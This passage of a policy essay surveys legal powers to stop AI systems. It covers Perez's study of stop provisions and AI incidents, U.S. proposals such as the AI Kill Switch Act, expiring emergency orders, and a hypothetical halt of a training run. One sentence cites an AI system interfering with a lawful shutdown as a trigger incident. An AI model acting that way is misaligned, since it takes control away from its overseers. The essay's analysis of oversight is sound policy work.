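In the example, the offices also have to be unaware of each other's findings. If they pool what they know, they can jointly ask for 40 again. Keeping findings separate conflicts with the usual advice that agencies should share information so that they speak consistently. The offices could partly do both by filing separate reports first and comparing them afterwards.

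It is unclear how serious the problem is. The study of American bank examiners found no sign that they went easy on banks in the hope of a job. In AI policy the most visible lobbying goes straight to the president, and dividing power among agencies whose heads he can dismiss does little to counter it.

### Perez's survey and incident study

*The Law of Stop* contains the most detailed evidence on who can currently stop AI systems. Perez examined forty instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contained a binding requirement to stop something or to build in the ability to stop it.

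| Instrument | What it provides |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Businesses must suspend high-risk systems that may be dangerous; the Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Any central agency can require an emergency shutdown |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order a company to end a violation, after an investigation |
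| Vietnam, Law on AI | Companies must act on serious incidents; agencies can require suspension or recall |
| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | Regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a problem |
| China, rules on human-like AI of 2026 | Providers must limit or stop a service facing a major security threat; regulators can stop it too |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke the licence of a customer that disables the labelling of AI output |

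Of the seven laws, only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean ones cover a system while it is running, and none has a provision aimed at a training run. Perez left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving, and doesn't claim that the list is complete.

In the second part of the study, Perez examined what happens when AI causes harm. Perez took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify each one independently. Perez had fixed the categories beforehand and settled disagreements by set rules, judging the hard cases personally. Excluding cases in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

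Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%. In the other 241, the stop came from:

- the company itself in 76 cases
- a government agency in 58
- a court in 41
- a platform or cloud provider in 34
- an automatic cut-off inside the system in 32.

Perez judged that in 632 of the cases without a stop, one had been possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126) was missing. For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, technology was missing more often (30 cases) than authority (5).

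These figures have weaknesses. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, 5 needed correction. A stop that quietly prevents harm rarely gets reported, so the true share of cases in which nothing works is probably below 80%. Perez also classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem by convention, which raises the number of cases counted as missing authority. Because the database covers systems in use, it offers no direct evidence about halting training.

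The study gives some support to keeping several ways to stop a developer, since no single kind of institution produced even a third of the stops. It can't show that a single AI office would have done worse, because no such office existed.

Perez thinks that dividing the authority to give stop orders among several agencies would make coordination harder. Under Perez's proposal, the agency that oversees an AI system would issue any emergency order, and companies would carry it out. Perez identifies six points at which someone could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these points, and Perez wants the law to require each company to maintain a working way to stop the agent and to use it when ordered.

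### The proposals in Washington

| Proposal | Who could stop a developer | Would it reach training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's statutory process | The government, after outside testing | No, only releases |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Not expressly |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce | No, only foreign access |
| Industry-funded regulator | Perhaps an industry body | Unclear |
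| Regulation split among agencies | Several agencies, each in its own field | Undecided |
| Flexible executive action | The president, through existing laws | Doubtful |

Anthropic wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the June directive, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. The government could block a model that the testers found unacceptably risky. Separating the testers from the officials who decide would make a politically motivated order harder to justify. Vice President Vance is suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. He told reporters that it felt "a little bit like a bit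 of a Trojan horse", according to the Hindustan Times.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, comes closest to giving one office the power to stop a developer. The Homeland Security secretary would have to consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their consent. The secretary could act only after a "covered incident", such as an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, or a system's unintended conduct killing at least ten people or doing $100 million of damage.

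A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date for the order and no deadline for the court. It also does not prevent Commerce or the Pentagon from acting separately.

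The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein sees its passage as a sign that existing law may not cover such use. The Act would give Commerce firmer authority to issue another order like the June directive, but it would not require Commerce to give better reasons for one.

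The industry-funded regulator that Demis Hassabis proposed could draw on the companies' expertise, but its funding could leave it open to capture. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk objected that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and raised concerns about who would sit on it. Their motives were mixed too, since Zuckerberg and Musk lead competing companies and Huang's company sells chips to the whole industry. Hassabis's model, the brokers' regulator, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and similar oversight would reduce the danger.

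Scott Kupor of the president's AI task force, who has floated splitting regulation among agencies, also makes the main argument against a statute. Curi reports his worry that a law based on "a static set of knowledge" would have unintended consequences. That is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but not to leave out who decides and how a company can appeal, since those rules would go out of date more slowly. The kill switch bill already requires Homeland Security to update its main definitions every year.

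Maldonado would combine the two approaches. The administration could immediately adopt a protocol that gives developers written notice, time to fix the problem and a chance to appeal. Congress could put the voluntary testing order into law. Before restricting a model, officials would have to show that people can't already get the same ability from foreign or freely downloadable models.

### Orders that expire

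Congress could let one office act quickly and have others decide whether the order lasts. The Clean Air Act works similarly. When pollution threatens people and there is no time to sue first, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue an order that takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. To extend it, the agency has to go to court. Workplace safety law gives inspectors less power. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can warn the employer and the workers, but only a judge can order the danger removed.

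Perez's emergency order would follow the first model. It would give reasons, state what the company must do to resume, and expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary.

An end date on an order helps a company that is afraid to sue. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic negotiated over the June directive, and the first lawsuit came from one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, on June 23. If an order has an end date, the government has to go to court to keep it in force, so the company doesn't have to sue to end it. The end date also gives the company an assurance that doesn't depend on any official's goodwill.

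Officials could abuse the arrangement by issuing the same order again. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the moratorium as too sweeping, so the department withdrew it and issued a new one with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this was not contempt, because the judge's injunction covered only the first moratorium. To prevent this, an AI statute would need to forbid a second order based on the same evidence.

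Hastings-Woodhouse suggests separating the power to pause from the power to resume. In a proposal for a government-run AI project, either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of experts authorized by Congress would approve new training. The same idea could work for private developers if several agencies could raise an alarm but only one office could order a pause.

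### Six hours to halt a training run

Suppose the developer with 50,000 chips is on day 80 of its 90-day training run. The NSA has tested an early copy of the model and believes the finished version could break a widely used form of encryption. The test is classified because disclosing it would reveal the weakness. Homeland Security gives the company six hours to stop the run.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not authorise this, since a worrying test result is not a covered incident. Under an expiring order, events might go like this:

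1. The company saves a copy of the half-trained model and halts the run. The written order names the run, gives an unclassified reason and expires in seven days.
2. Employees with security clearances see the evidence and can answer it.
3. By the third day, CAISSI writes its own assessment, working from the raw test results before it sees the NSA's conclusion.
4. By the seventh day, a judge with access to the classified material extends the order for up to 60 days or lets it lapse. The judge can extend it only if CAISSI agrees that the danger is real.

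No other federal office could restrict the same run on the same evidence.

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a week of idle chips would cost about $17 million. Sixty days would cost $144 million and could use up much of the company's lead over its rivals. A mistaken first order is therefore tolerable, but a mistaken extension could do enough harm that any extension should go before a judge.

The six-hour deadline is harder to defend. Six hours is less than 0.3% of a 90-day run, so officials who fear the finished model could take a day to consult first. They would need to act within hours only if the run was about to end, or if someone was about to use or steal an early copy of the model. The order should have to state what could go wrong within a day.

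Courts can handle secret evidence, though not very well. In an emergency, the attorney general may start national-security surveillance without a warrant and apply to a special court within seven days. That court usually hears only the government's side and has approved nearly all requests, so a lawyer with a security clearance should argue the developer's case. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned wind-farm company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but not to see the classified evidence. A developer that saw only the unclassified evidence could do little to challenge a secret test.

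The weakest part of the design is CAISSI's independence. The government's best codebreakers work for the NSA, so CAISSI might have to borrow them to check the NSA's own finding. Academic cryptographers with clearances would give a more independent opinion, but the government would have to recruit and vet them before the emergency, because Anthropic's clearance took 18 months.
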